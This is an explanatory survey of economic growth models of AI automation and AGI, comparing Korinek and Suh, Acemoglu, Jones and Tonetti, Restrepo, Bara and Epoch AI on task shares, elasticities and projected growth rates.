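As long as labour is scarce, people do only the tasks that machines cannot do. Each automated task then gets *K*/Φ units of capital and each human task gets *L*/(1 − Φ) units of labour. With ρ = 1 − 1/σ, which is −1 for the chosen σ, output is

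$$Y=A\left[\Phi\left(\frac{K}{\Phi}\right)^{\rho}+(1-\Phi)\left(\frac{L}{1-\Phi}\right)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$ Automation spreads the capital more thinly and crowds the workers into fewer tasks. When the two amounts are equal, which happens when Φ = *K*/(*K* + *L*), labour is no longer scarcer than capital. Any further automation sends some workers back to tasks that machines can also do, and output becomes

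$$Y=A(K+L)$$

From then on, automating more tasks does not raise output. Growth comes only from building more capital, just as it would under full automation. If capital stayed at its starting level of 4.6, the economy would reach this point when 82% of tasks were automated. But people keep investing, so the point comes later.

In this model, growth therefore changes before AGI arrives. Labour stops being scarce while some tasks still need humans, and from then on the economy behaves as if it were fully automated.

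### Where the 2% and the 18% come from

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* contains four simulations:

| Scenario | Distribution of tasks | Full automation | Long-run growth of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Unbounded | Never | About 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Bounded | Year 20 | 18% a year |
| Aggressive AGI | Bounded | Year 5 | 18% a year |
| Bout of automation | Mixture of both | Never | About 2% a year, after a surge |

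The paper does not give a long-run growth rate for the last scenario, but the rate follows from that scenario's unbounded tail, in which the human share again shrinks by 1% a year. In *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future* (2023), Korinek had given business as usual and both AGI scenarios more than a 10% probability each.

The 2% follows from the ceiling on output under partial automation. With σ at 0.5, the ceiling is proportional to 1/(1 − Φ)², so it rises by about 2% a year when the human share, 1 − Φ, shrinks by 1% a year. Korinek and Suh chose this pace to resemble the past century in advanced countries.

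The 18% has nothing to do with tasks. Once output is *A*(*K* + *L*), people choose how much to save by weighing the return on capital against their impatience, and growth settles at

$$g_Y=\frac{A-\beta-\delta}{\eta}=\frac{0.5-0.04-0.1}{2}=0.18$$

This formula does not include the date of AGI or the distribution of complexity. The growth rate it gives is below the 30% threshold for explosive growth, but only because of the chosen preferences. If η were 1 instead of 2, the same economy would grow by 36% a year.

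The result also requires people to save 56% of output indefinitely. They save about a quarter at the start of the 20-year simulation. If they kept saving at that rate, growth after full automation would be only 2.5% a year, because a quarter of output buys new capital worth 12.5% of the existing stock, while 10% of the stock wears out. Erdil and Besiroglu needed a saving rate of only about 20% for growth above 30%, because they assumed much more productive machines. The value of *A*, at which each unit of capital produces half its own value in a year, therefore matters as much as AGI itself. Korinek and Suh call it a standard value, but nobody has observed it in an economy that can run without workers.

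### Growth during the transition

Korinek and Suh show the path of output only as a chart. Solving their equations with the published parameters gives approximately these rates for the 20-year case:

| Year | Automated share | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 5% |
| 5 | 71% | 8% |
| 10 | 80% | 11% |
| 15 | 90% | 17% |
| 20 | 100% | 18% |

Growth starts at more than twice its business-as-usual rate, passes 10% in about the ninth year and reaches 18% about three years before AGI. Labour stops being scarce in about year 18 or 19, and growth does not change on the date AGI arrives.

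In the five-year case, output grows by almost 20% a year from the beginning. Growth then runs a little above 20% until labour stops being scarce in the fourth year, and settles at 18%. Both AGI scenarios end with the same growth rate, so bringing AGI forward by 15 years makes fast growth start sooner without changing its eventual rate.

The immediate jump comes from the encoding. Under business as usual, the automated share of tasks rises by about 0.4 percentage points in the first year. Automating the remaining 39% on schedule requires an increase of 2 points a year in the 20-year case and almost 8 in the five-year case. Under the chosen distribution, that pace starts on the first day. A larger *b* would automate even more tasks early on and fewer at the end, with the same date for AGI. A smaller *b* would postpone much of the acceleration.

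### The race between automation and capital

An economy with an unbounded tail can also lose its scarcity of labour. When the automated share is close to 1, the amount of capital needed to keep labour scarce grows at a rate of about λ*g*. Capital itself can grow by at most 18% a year with the chosen parameters. Labour therefore stays scarce forever only if

$$\lambda g\le\frac{A-\beta-\delta}{\eta}$$

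If automation is faster than this threshold, there are soon too few machines to do all the tasks they could do. People then work on the same tasks as machines, and wages fall to what a unit of capital earns. If automation is slower, capital keeps up and machines are abundant. The remaining human tasks then limit output, so the people who do them become more valuable, and wages rise forever even though the human share of tasks approaches zero.

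One version of Korinek and Suh's abstract requires a sufficiently thick tail, and another requires automation to proceed sufficiently slowly. These conditions are equivalent because only the product λ*g* matters. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the tail is thick enough when each OOM automates less than about 16% of the tasks still left to humans. If compute grows only at the pace of Moore's law, an OOM takes more than six years, and the limit rises to about 70%. The same distribution may therefore keep labour scarce at one pace of progress but not at another.

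Output growth has a lower threshold:

| Annual decline in the human share, λ*g* | Long-run output growth | Does labour stay scarce? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | Yes |
| 5% | 10% | Yes |
| 9% to 18% | 18% | Yes |
| Above 18% | 18% | No |

Up to 9%, growth is twice the rate at which the human share shrinks, because bottlenecks set the pace. Above that, capital cannot grow fast enough to exploit all the new automation. (One lemma in the paper states that growth tends to 18% whenever the automated share approaches 1. Business as usual is a counterexample, and the paper's later proposition gives the correct result.)

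An economy with no hardest task never reaches AGI, but it can grow as fast in the long run as one that does, because growth depends on how quickly the human share shrinks.

In the bout-of-automation scenario, AI quickly takes over a large fraction of tasks, perhaps most cognitive work, but leaves an unbounded tail of tasks that technology, law or custom protects. Labour loses its scarcity much as in the five-year case, then regains it around year 9, when enough capital has accumulated. Output surges, but growth eventually falls back to the slow pace set by the tail.

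### Minerals and research

Two extensions change the long-run results in opposite directions. In the first, production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. Capital then becomes less productive as it accumulates, until people stop adding to it. Growth ends, and labour stops being scarce even with a thick tail. The 18% is permanent only if no such fixed input limits production.

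In the second extension, machines also take over research, which raises *A*. Let Γ be the automated share of research tasks and θ a measure of how much existing knowledge helps to produce new knowledge. Output then becomes infinite in finite time once

$$\frac{\Gamma}{(1-\Phi)(1-\theta)}>1$$

The economy can meet this condition long before Φ reaches 1, so the explosion does not require AGI. But the derivation sets σ to 1, which removes the ceilings that hold back a partly automated economy and makes the condition very easy to satisfy. If research is as automated as production was at the start of the simulations and θ is 0, the left side is already about 1.55, so the explosion should be under way.

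In more recent work, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) give research a much smaller role in the near term. Even in their extreme scenario, the stock of ideas rises by only 0.6% by 2030. They think this is probably an underestimate, because their model excludes feedback from research to AI's own abilities.

### Whether today's data can reveal an upper limit

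Everything AI can do now lies in the lower part of the distribution, and a bounded and an unbounded distribution can look almost the same there. Suppose one economy is on the 20-year path to AGI, while in another the human share shrinks by 5% a year forever. Both start with the same share and the same pace of automation:

| Year | Human share, with an upper limit | Human share, without one |
|---|---|---|
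| 0 | 39.2% | 39.2% |
| 2 | 35.3% | 35.5% |
| 5 | 29.4% | 30.5% |
| 10 | 19.6% | 23.8% |
| 15 | 9.8% | 18.5% |
| 20 | 0% | 14.4% |

After five years the difference is about one percentage point, which is far too small to detect when estimates of what AI can do differ by a factor of ten. Yet one economy is on a path to AGI and 18% growth, while the other is on a path to 10% growth without AGI. Output data would not distinguish them early either, because output depends on the same shares, though investors who knew which path they were on would save differently.

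The latest measurements have the same limitation. Korinek and colleagues estimate from records of how people use Anthropic's assistant Claude that AI affected 14% of the economy's tasks in mid-2026. They project this share along an S-shaped curve with an assumed ceiling of 62.4%, which represents all cognitive work. In their middle scenario, the share reaches 30% at the start of 2030. A curve with a ceiling of 100% can pass through the same two points, and in early 2028 it would differ from theirs by less than half a percentage point.

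Past growth is a weak test of the distribution's shape. If the frontier first followed Moore's law and then the faster growth of training compute, *g* rose fourfold. With an unchanged tail, output growth should eventually have risen from 2% to 8%, but it has not. The frontier might not follow training compute, each OOM might now automate a smaller fraction of the remaining work than before, or slow adoption could be hiding the change. None of these explanations establishes whether the tail ends.

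The case for an upper limit therefore rests on theory. Korinek and Suh argue that a human brain performs a finite amount of computation, so the tasks it can do must have finite complexity. This is a good reason to expect a limit on the compute needed to perform a task, but it doesn't imply a comparable limit on the compute needed to train a system to do it. Cotra's estimates of training compute, some of which also start from the brain, span 17 orders of magnitude.

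A computational limit would not guarantee full automation because, as Korinek and Suh point out, people may want to keep human priests, judges and lawmakers even if machines could do the work. They model this with a second distribution, which gives the level the automation index must reach before society agrees to automate each task. So the distribution that determines output may have no upper limit even if the technical one does. Even good measurements of AI's abilities would not show which tasks people will refuse to hand over.

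## Models with a rising automated share and no AGI point

If people keep some tasks for themselves no matter how good AI becomes, full automation never happens, and growth depends on how quickly machines take over the other tasks. Several economists who expect small or slow effects from AI use models without an AGI date. The simplest of these models also leaves out how the automated share changes over time. It uses only estimates of how many tasks AI will affect within ten years and how much money this will save.

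### Acemoglu's ten-year gain

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from given amounts of capital and labour. The calculation uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which applies to small changes in competitive economies. If an activity accounts for 5% of all costs and a new technology makes it 10% cheaper, productivity rises by about 5% of 10%, or 0.5%. For AI, the gain is the share of tasks affected, times the saving in labour costs, times labour's share of cost:

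$$\Delta\,\text{TFP}\approx 0.046\times 0.27\times 0.535\approx 0.0066$$

The first number combines two estimates. AI could help with about 20% of work, weighted by pay, and firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. The 23% comes from research on computer vision, so applying it to language models is a guess. The 27% saving is the average from two studies, of writing tasks and customer support. Labour is a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, so a 27% saving on labour reduces their total cost by about 14%.

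Acemoglu estimates a gain in TFP of at most 0.66% over ten years. The estimate in an early draft was 0.71%, falling below 0.55% after adjusting for tasks that are harder for AI to learn because success depends on context and is difficult to measure. Output rises by more than TFP because higher productivity also encourages investment. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports his estimate of the GDP gain as 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade. For comparison, the US economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1947.

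Marginal Revolution's blog post about the draft, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), stressed that the 0.71% is a total for ten years, or about 0.07% a year. The gain is also a one-off. Once firms have made the savings, output stays higher, but growth returns to its earlier rate unless AI takes on more tasks or becomes cheaper at the same ones. The formula has no mechanism for either, and no research that AI could speed up.

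Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and, after changing them, estimated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to TFP growth, about ten times his estimate. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Acemoglu's paper describes four ways for AI to raise productivity. His 0.66% figure covers only two of these, the automation of more tasks and the help AI gives workers with the tasks they keep. It does not include gains from machines getting better at tasks they already do.

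Acemoglu's formula can't produce explosive growth with any inputs. If AI affected every task and reduced labour costs to zero, TFP would rise by 53.5% in ten years, or 4.4% a year, with the same labour share. The formula relies on Hulten's theorem, an approximation for small changes that becomes inaccurate long before this point. The theorem also makes the elasticity of substitution irrelevant, because bottlenecks have no effect on the first small saving. Acemoglu's low estimate therefore comes from a small share of tasks and a modest saving on each, not from bottlenecks. Someone who expects AGI within the decade needs a different formula as well as different numbers.

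### A constant fraction of the remaining tasks

For faster growth to last, machines have to keep taking over tasks. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), considered an economy where they take over a constant fraction *x* of the remaining tasks each year:

$$\frac{df}{dt}=x\,(1-f),\qquad 1-f_t=(1-f_0)\,e^{-xt}$$

This is the path of Korinek and Suh's unbounded case, with *x* in place of λ*g*. Their formula for output applies here too. With a fixed number of workers *L*, and without the constant *A*, it can be rearranged as

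$$Y=\left[\left(K f^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}\right)^{\rho}+\left(L\,(1-f)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}\right)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

The loss from spreading capital over more tasks fades as *f* approaches 1, but the gain from concentrating workers on fewer tasks never does. The factor that multiplies *L* is the same one that set the ceiling on the labour composite, and it grows at the rate *x*/(1 − σ). The economy therefore behaves as if its workforce were growing at that rate. If people save a constant and sufficient share of output, capital eventually grows at the same pace, and so does output:

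$$g=\frac{x}{1-\sigma}$$

With *x* at 1% a year and σ at 0.5, this gives the 2% annual growth of Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario. The human share of tasks halves about every 69 years, and each halving makes the workforce four times as effective. Cutting the human share from 2% to 1% raises output by the same proportion as cutting it from 40% to 20%, although far fewer tasks are automated. An economy can therefore automate work for centuries without growing faster, which fits the steady growth of about 2% a year in US income per person since the late nineteenth century.

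Workers also keep a steady share of income in this model, because of the Baumol effect. According to an essay on BBVA OpenMind, a Spanish bank's website, earlier models could explain a steady capital share only if new tasks for humans kept arriving. Aghion and his co-authors get a steady capital share with a fixed list of tasks.

If machines take over the last task, growth instead comes from building more capital, as in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios. If people save a fraction *s* of output, the growth rate is *sA* − δ, where *A* is the productivity of capital and δ is its depreciation rate. This rate is constant if technology doesn't improve, but it rises without limit if technology keeps improving. If machines also do all the research, income can become infinite in finite time.

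### Measuring the automation rate

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimated from US history how fast automation has proceeded and how much it contributed to growth. In their model, people and machines each have their own productivity at every task, and a firm switches to machines when they become cheaper. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch by itself adds nothing to TFP. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people. Acemoglu, by contrast, counts the saving from a switch and leaves out the later improvement.

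This reasoning leads to a simple way of dividing up past growth:

$$\text{TFP growth}=\text{baseline}+s_K\times(\text{machines' improvement}-\text{people's improvement})$$

Here *s*_K is capital's share of income, and the baseline includes people's improvement at their tasks and every source of productivity growth other than better machines. Official statistics give TFP growth and the capital share, but there are no statistics on the share of tasks that machines do. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate, decade by decade, how far firms had automated each one. For private business as a whole, the averages were as follows (the last column is calculated from the shares):

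| Year | Automated share of tasks | Average automation rate since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% | |
| 1975 | 55% | 1.6% a year |
| 2000 | 72% | 1.9% a year |
| 2023 | 81% | 1.7% a year |

The rate has been very steady, as Aghion and his co-authors assumed. The list includes only tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could do in principle, and it counts tasks automated by tractors and elevators as well as by software. An automated share of 81% therefore doesn't mean that the economy is close to AGI.

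With σ at 0.3, an automation rate of 1.7% makes labour about 2.4% more effective each year. Labour's measured effectiveness grew by 2.3% a year between 1950 and 2023, so automation accounts for all of that growth, and the baseline rate is at most −0.1% a year. TFP grew by 1.2% a year and capital's share averaged 35%, which implies that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The baseline rate and the 3.6-point gap are bounds because the calculation assumes that newly automated tasks use at least as much labour as the average task still done by people.

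In another calculation, Jones and Tonetti let machines improve as they did historically but stop them from taking over any new tasks after 1950. At least 87% of TFP growth disappears, because the tasks that machines haven't taken over become bottlenecks.

The weakest part of the method is its reliance on ChatGPT to estimate the automation rate. If the true rate were half the estimate, the lower bound on machines' advantage would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. The January version of the paper warned that better estimates of this rate could change the results.

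### The projections for 2040 and 2060

In the model, part of output funds research. New ideas make machines more productive, so firms automate more tasks, which raises output and funds more research. Jones and Tonetti projected growth from 2020 under three alternative assumptions about the hardest tasks: machines eventually do all of them, people keep about 3% forever, or the human share approaches zero without reaching it (their baseline).

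The elasticity σ fell from 0.5 in the January 2026 version to 0.3 in the March version. Published estimates of how easily capital replaces labour mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and these should be upper limits for σ because they include firms' decisions to automate. Jones and Tonetti also point out that the share of income paid to the owners of computers has fallen from about 4.3% in 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. Prices have fallen by more than enough to offset the growth in quantity, as expected if the elasticity is low.

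| Simulation | σ | Income per person above trend in 2040 | In 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January version, historical pattern continues | 0.5 | 4% | 19% |
| March version, historical pattern continues | 0.3 | 3% | 13% |
| March version, all machines improve as fast as in the computer industry | 0.3 | 140% | Infinite, unless people must always do some tasks |

In the second row, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Income follows almost the same path for 75 years under all three assumptions about the hardest tasks, so whether AGI ever arrives makes no visible difference to income this century. In the third row, growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040.

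These estimates are still changing. In May 2026 slides for a talk called *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gave gains of 4% and 15% for the historical pattern, and 13% growth in 2040 for the fast case. The January version also tested a one-off 25% increase in research productivity, which raised the 2040 gain from 4% to 22%. A modest change in how well AI helps researchers therefore affects the gain more than the difference between any two versions of the slow case.

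### Why the acceleration is slow

How much machines contribute to growth depends on their share of income, which is much smaller than their share of tasks. In 2023 machines did 81% of the tasks in Jones and Tonetti's data, but capital earned only 42% of income. In the baseline, further automation makes more tasks cheap, so capital's share of income barely rises and faster progress in machines still has a limited effect on growth.

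Jones and Tonetti calculate this limit for an extreme case in which machines can do unlimited cognitive work and nothing else changes. Cognitive work earns perhaps a third of US output, yet with σ at 0.3, output would rise by only about 18%. Unlimited software, which is about 2% of output, would add less than 1%. The 18% figure assumes that displaced workers stay idle. If they moved to the remaining jobs and were as productive as the people already doing them, output would rise by about 48%, which is a large but one-time gain.

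Whether research can sustain an acceleration depends on a measure of feedback, Φ. If total output rises by 1%, the extra research eventually raises income per person by Φ%. When Φ is below 1, each round of feedback is smaller than the last, and growth settles at

$$g=\frac{\Phi\,n}{1-\Phi}$$

where *n* is population growth. When Φ is above 1, growth explodes. With the historical pattern Φ is 0.95, so income per person would eventually grow by 19% a year, but the approach to that rate takes well over a century. With the speed of the computer industry, Φ is 2.06. A simplified version of the model then gives infinite income after 23 years, whereas the full simulation takes about 40, because people still have to do some tasks in the meantime.

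The 19% long-run growth rate is very sensitive to Φ. It would be 9% if Φ were 0.90 and 32% if Φ were 0.97. In January Φ was 1.40, so the baseline ended in an explosion, while in March the same baseline ended in steady growth. (The March parameter table seems to have two values swapped. As printed, they would put Φ at about 1.13 and bring the explosion back.) The projections for 2040 and 2060 are more robust because they depend mainly on how slowly the feedback builds up from its starting point.

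Part of the projected acceleration comes from the simulation's assumption that a historical drag on growth slowly fades to zero, rather than from feedback. The historical data imply that sources of productivity other than better machines and better workers reduced growth by about 0.6 percentage points a year. If that drag disappeared completely, growth would rise by at least 0.6 points, which is more than the whole projected rise from 2.0% to 2.5% by 2075. If it persists, the slow case could be even slower.

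### A machine that history does not contain

The data behind these estimates end between 2017 and 2023, and no machine in that period could do most cognitive work. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, argues that AI has broken the old trend because its learning now transfers between tasks. Earlier machines had to be designed for each task, which left a long tail of work that was slow to automate. The blogger cites METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, expects robots that match a typical human worker by about 2030, and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

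Jones and Tonetti answer with the simulation in which every machine improves as fast as those in the computer industry. They regard their two cases as extremes and expect reality to be a mixture of both. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) adds that even very capable machines leave people with important decisions, such as which hypothesis to test, and that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of these bottleneck tasks. In the slides for the talk, he mentions self-driving cars, which are still spreading slowly more than twenty years after the early competitions.

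This answers only half of the objection. The fast case allows for quicker progress than the economy has ever seen, but it still assumes that automation follows the pattern seen in specialised machines. In the computer industry, firms automated about 4% of the remaining tasks each year, and at that rate the human share takes 17 years to halve. AGI by 2030 would require much faster automation than this supposedly extreme case. However, the forecast of capable robots by 2030 relies largely on extending progress in cognitive work to physical work, and there is much less evidence for that than for progress in software.

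### The rate matters more than the elasticity

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to economists taking bottlenecks more seriously. Bayesian Investor agrees that a low elasticity explains most of Jones's slow growth. But changing the elasticity alone is hard to reconcile with past growth. With the past automation rate of 1.7%, the formula *x*/(1 − σ) gives growth of 30% only if the elasticity σ is about 0.93. The same elasticity would have produced 30% growth since 1950, unless something else had almost exactly cancelled it.

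The future automation rate has no such constraint. With σ at 0.3, growth of 30% requires automating about 17% of the remaining tasks each year, ten times the historical rate, and investing enough to supply the machines. With σ at 0.5, the required rate is about 12%. Someone who expects AGI soon should therefore change the automation rate first and can keep economists' estimates of the elasticity.

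In the model of Aghion and his co-authors, AGI can have a date only if the rate at which machines take over the remaining tasks rises without limit. If machines took over the last 19% of tasks evenly over ten years, they would take over a tenth of the remaining tasks in the first year, a fifth in the sixth and all of them in the tenth.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, assuming that machines can eventually do every task has no visible effect for 75 years if progress continues at historical rates. An earlier effect requires assuming that machines improve much faster or that research becomes much more productive. To match Bayesian Investor's forecast, the human share of tasks would have to fall from 19% in 2023 to perhaps 1% in 2030, which means automating about a third of the remaining tasks every year.

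Bayesian Investor also argues that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the bottleneck. That is true in Jones and Tonetti's simulation, because all machines in it improve at the same rate. In a real economy without human bottlenecks, some machine tasks or inputs would still improve more slowly than others. The blogger expects energy to be one of the slower inputs. If the elasticity were low, scarce energy would then limit growth much as scarce labour did before.

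## Cognitive work only, or every task

Bayesian Investor's forecast of explosive growth by 2040 relies on capable robots as well as software, but many definitions of AGI don't require robots. In *Discussion*, a comment on a paper about the AGI economy, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) note that technical definitions focus on cognitive abilities rather than economic performance. A developer could therefore reach AGI by such a definition while the share of tasks automated in a growth model was still far below 1.

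Suppose AI does every cognitive task, and these make up half of all tasks. The labour composite can then rise to at most about 5.8 times its level without automation, according to the ceiling formula from the first section with ρ at −0.65. The limit disappears only if AI also does the physical half.

Modellers also define cognitive work differently. Davidson counts much of a plumber's work as cognitive. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, separate work that people can do virtually from work that requires a body. They class surgery and classroom teaching as physical, although both take a lot of thought. *GATE* treats all tasks alike, so it doesn't need the distinction.

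### Restrepo's premise: a finite price for every task

The paper that Thompson and colleagues discuss has the widest possible coverage. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, represents AGI by the assumption that a finite amount of compute is enough to do any work people do. The amount of a task ω done at time *t* is

$$X_t(\omega)=L_t(\omega)+\frac{Q_t(\omega)}{\alpha_t(\omega)}$$

where *L* is human labour, *Q* is the compute devoted to the task, and α is the compute needed to match one unit of labour. As long as nobody knows how to automate a task, its α is infinite. Restrepo assumes that every α becomes finite by some date *T*(ω) and then settles at a final value, and that the economy's total compute grows without limit.

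Restrepo's model covers physical work because it lets *Q* stand for energy as well as computation and assumes that computers can control whatever machines a task requires. The machines cost nothing in the model. For work that seems to need a human touch, such as therapy, Restrepo assumes that enough extra compute can make up for the lack of one, so α is high but finite.

Restrepo then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work is essential for growth, meaning that output cannot increase indefinitely unless the amount of this work also increases or an extra unit of it becomes infinitely valuable. His possible examples include producing energy and advancing science. With supplementary work, output can increase indefinitely while the amount of this work stays fixed and the value of an extra unit stays finite. Hospitality, crafts and academic economics may be supplementary.

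The CES formula in the earlier models cannot represent supplementary work. If σ is below 1, a fixed amount of any task limits output. If σ is above 1, output can keep growing while the amount of a task stays fixed, but the value of an extra unit of that task still rises without limit, so the task counts as a bottleneck.

AI eventually automates all bottleneck work. Suppose AI did some bottleneck tasks and people did the rest. The output of AI's tasks would grow with compute while the output of the human tasks stayed fixed, so extra human work would become more and more valuable. At some point, it would be worth moving compute to the human tasks, however high their α.

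Once compute does some of every task, a person working on task ω saves α(ω) units of compute that the economy can use elsewhere. Human labour is then equivalent to additional compute. If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

$$Y_t=A\left(Q_t+\sum_{\omega}\alpha(\omega)L_t(\omega)\right)$$

where *A* is the output from one unit of compute. The human term is limited and *Q* is not, so output eventually grows at the same rate as compute. Supplementary work adds only a limited amount and doesn't change this result.

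Restrepo cites figures showing that the world's computing capacity rose from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ FLOP per second between 1980 and 2007, or about 29% a year. Output growing at that rate would fall just short of the explosive threshold. But output follows compute closely only when machines supply far more computation than people do. If one worker is equivalent to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, the low end of one range Restrepo gives for the brain, then 3.6 billion workers are equivalent to 3.6 × 10²⁵. He puts current computing capacity at 10²¹. Even if capacity doubled every year, it would take about 15 years to match the human contribution, and output would then grow only half as fast as compute.

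Restrepo's model therefore describes the long run without predicting when it arrives. He doesn't specify the dates *T*(ω), and the path of compute comes from outside the model. The long-run results are the same whether the last task becomes possible to automate in 2030 or 2130. He describes two extreme transitions. If algorithms are the constraint, firms automate each task as soon as that becomes possible. If compute is the constraint, they wait until they have enough of it to make automation worthwhile, so AGI can exist for years before growth follows compute.

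Thompson and colleagues think that wait could be long. They cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision can already do, which found that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. They also doubt that compute will keep growing as it has, because annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. However, the parallel computing chips that AI uses have kept improving for longer.

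They also suggest a less demanding definition, under which AGI only has to do a set of tasks whose automation alone would let output grow without limit. In the CES formula, σ measures how well cognitive work can replace physical work. AI that does all cognitive work and nothing else meets this definition if σ is 1 or more, and fails it if σ is lower.

Restrepo also considers AI that does scientific research. Output then grows 1 + 1/β times as fast as compute, where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Growth doesn't explode, because higher output never speeds up the growth of compute. In Davidson's model and *GATE*, higher output does speed it up, because some of that output is invested in chips.

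### A higher price for physical tasks

Restrepo lets the compute required vary from task to task but doesn't say which tasks require the most. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, assigns higher requirements to physical tasks. Moravec's paradox is the observation that computers do poorly at perception and movement, which people find easy, but do well at logic and mathematics, which people find hard. Bara puts the requirement at 10¹¹ to 10¹³ FLOP per second for cognitive tasks and 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ for sensorimotor tasks, such as handling objects. He allows it to be infinite for some essential physical tasks.

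An infinite cost changes Restrepo's main result, because compute can no longer replace people everywhere. Bara uses a production function with σ equal to 1. If physical work has weight *w* in it, output grows at

$$g_Y=(1-w)\,g_Q+w\,(g_L+g_A)$$

where the terms are the growth rates of compute, the workforce and workers' productivity. With *w* at one half, output gets only half of the growth in compute, and workers keep half of all income instead of a share that shrinks to zero. If the cost of physical tasks is high but finite, Restrepo's result still holds in the end, provided that compute keeps growing.

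In Bara's numerical example, an hour of cognitive work takes 10¹⁴ FLOP and an hour of physical work takes 10²¹. Compute starts at 10²² FLOP a year and grows by 22% annually. Machines take over all cognitive work after 11.5 years and can start on physical work after 92.1. If we solve the example for output, growth rises from about 2% a year to 10% by the first date, stays there for eighty years, and then climbs towards 22%.

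The evidence for these compute requirements is weak. For the physical range, Bara cites *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024), which has no separate estimate for sensorimotor tasks. It estimates that the whole brain uses 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, and the top of Bara's range is a hundred times higher than the top of that one. Erdil also attributes the difficulty of physical tasks to algorithms and data, because evolution had a very long time to improve perception and movement. If he is right, robots need better methods more than they need more compute. In Restrepo's terms, physical tasks would have a later *T*(ω), but not necessarily a higher α.

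The range for cognitive work comes from estimates for GPT-4. It seems closer to the computation needed to produce about one word of output than to the computation needed to replace a person. GPT-4 also couldn't do most cognitive jobs.

The example also combines the lowest compute requirement for cognitive tasks with the highest for physical tasks, a gap of seven orders of magnitude. With the narrowest gap the ranges allow, two orders of magnitude, the two dates would be 23 years apart instead of about 80. The example also seems to have a unit error. Bara gives global AI capacity as 10²² FLOP per second, but the example uses 10²² FLOP per year, which is about 30 million times less. With the larger figure, there is enough compute for all cognitive work from the start, and automation of physical work begins after about six years. That wait rises to about 50 years if the example's workforce of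 about 500,000 full-time workers is also replaced with the world's 3.6 billion.

Even the general premise is uncertain. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay on predicting AI progress, argues that nobody has ever tested it, and that researchers notice the tasks that fit the pattern and ignore the many that are easy, or hard, for both people and machines. Computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until deep learning brought sudden progress around 2012. Bara's formula still usefully describes what happens if some essential physical work resists automation, but his numbers don't show how long that will last.

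### Epoch's estimate for remote work

Epoch AI's 2025 article *Consequences of automating remote work* leaves physical tasks to people, which avoids the cost of automating them. Its milestone is AI that can do all work people can do entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection. To measure this work, an Epoch researcher had the language model GPT-4o label every job task in O*NET, a US government database of occupations, and checked a small random sample by hand. About 34% of the tasks could be done remotely. The five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations, so this milestone would automate parts of many jobs but few whole ones.

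An earlier study by Dingel and Neiman found that people could do 37% of US jobs from home, and that these jobs accounted for 46% of wages. Kording and Marinescu cite 60% as the share of workers who could telework at the height of the pandemic, and Korinek and colleagues use 62.4% as the share of tasks that are cognitive. These figures measure different things, but treating each as the automated share shows how much the ceiling on the labour composite depends on coverage. At ρ = −0.65, the ceiling is 2.9 for a share of 34%, 4.8 for 46%, 10 for 60% and 12 for 62.4%.

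Epoch AI combines remote work *R* and other work *N* in a CES formula:

$$Y=A\left[0.34\,R^{\rho}+0.66\,N^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

The article then multiplies the number of remote workers by 100 to 1,000 and assumes that half of the displaced people move into other work. The formula doesn't include capital. Ten billion digital workers would need the computing capacity of about 250 million Nvidia H100 chips, which is possible in the early 2030s, according to the article.

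The article uses several kinds of evidence for σ. US output fell by only about 9% in early 2020, when roughly a third of workers began working remotely, and fitting the formula to data from 2008 onwards gives a σ of 12.9, though the researcher warns against trusting that number. Another approach treats remote work as skilled labour and other work as unskilled. A review of 682 estimates of how easily one replaces the other found values mostly between 1 and 3, or about 4 after correcting for publication bias. The article's pessimistic limit is 0.5, a common assumption for food and other goods.

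The next table applies the article's formula to four values of σ. The article itself reports results for 0.5 and 10.

| σ | Output with 100 times the remote workers | Output with 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 times | 1.9 times |
| 1 | 6 times | 12 times |
| 4 | 26 times | 240 times |
| 10 | 31 times | 300 times |

Output doubles in the article's pessimistic case and increases more than tenfold in its optimistic case, which the researcher finds more likely. Spread over a decade, these increases mean growth of about 7% and more than 25% a year. Whether σ is above or below 1 matters much more than whether it is 4 or 10.

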